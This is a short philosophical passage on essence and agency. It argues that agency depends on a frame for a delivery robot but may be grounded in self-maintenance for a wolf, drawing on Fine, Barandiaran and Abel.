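The claim that a delivery robot is essentially an agent could be true for one frame and false for another, so anyone who holds the essence view must specify the frame. Suppose that the robot is essentially an agent without reference to any frame, and that whether it is an agent depends on an observer's arbitrary choice. An observer could then end the robot's existence by adopting a stricter standard for goals. Nobody can destroy a robot that way, so at least one of these assumptions is false.

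Fine's stricter notion of essence is harder to combine with frames. Someone's arbitrary choice of frame can't be part of what a wolf is, so agency could be essential to the wolf only if the frame came from the wolf itself. Barandiaran offers something like this in Facal's report, where he says that agents actively maintain themselves and that certain outcomes matter to them. Abel and colleagues could answer that using self-maintenance as the standard is one more commitment. But once we have made it, the wolf's own body largely determines where the wolf ends and what counts as failure for it, since it will starve if it doesn't eat. The delivery robot's boundary and goal come from a specification that its makers could rewrite without changing the robot.
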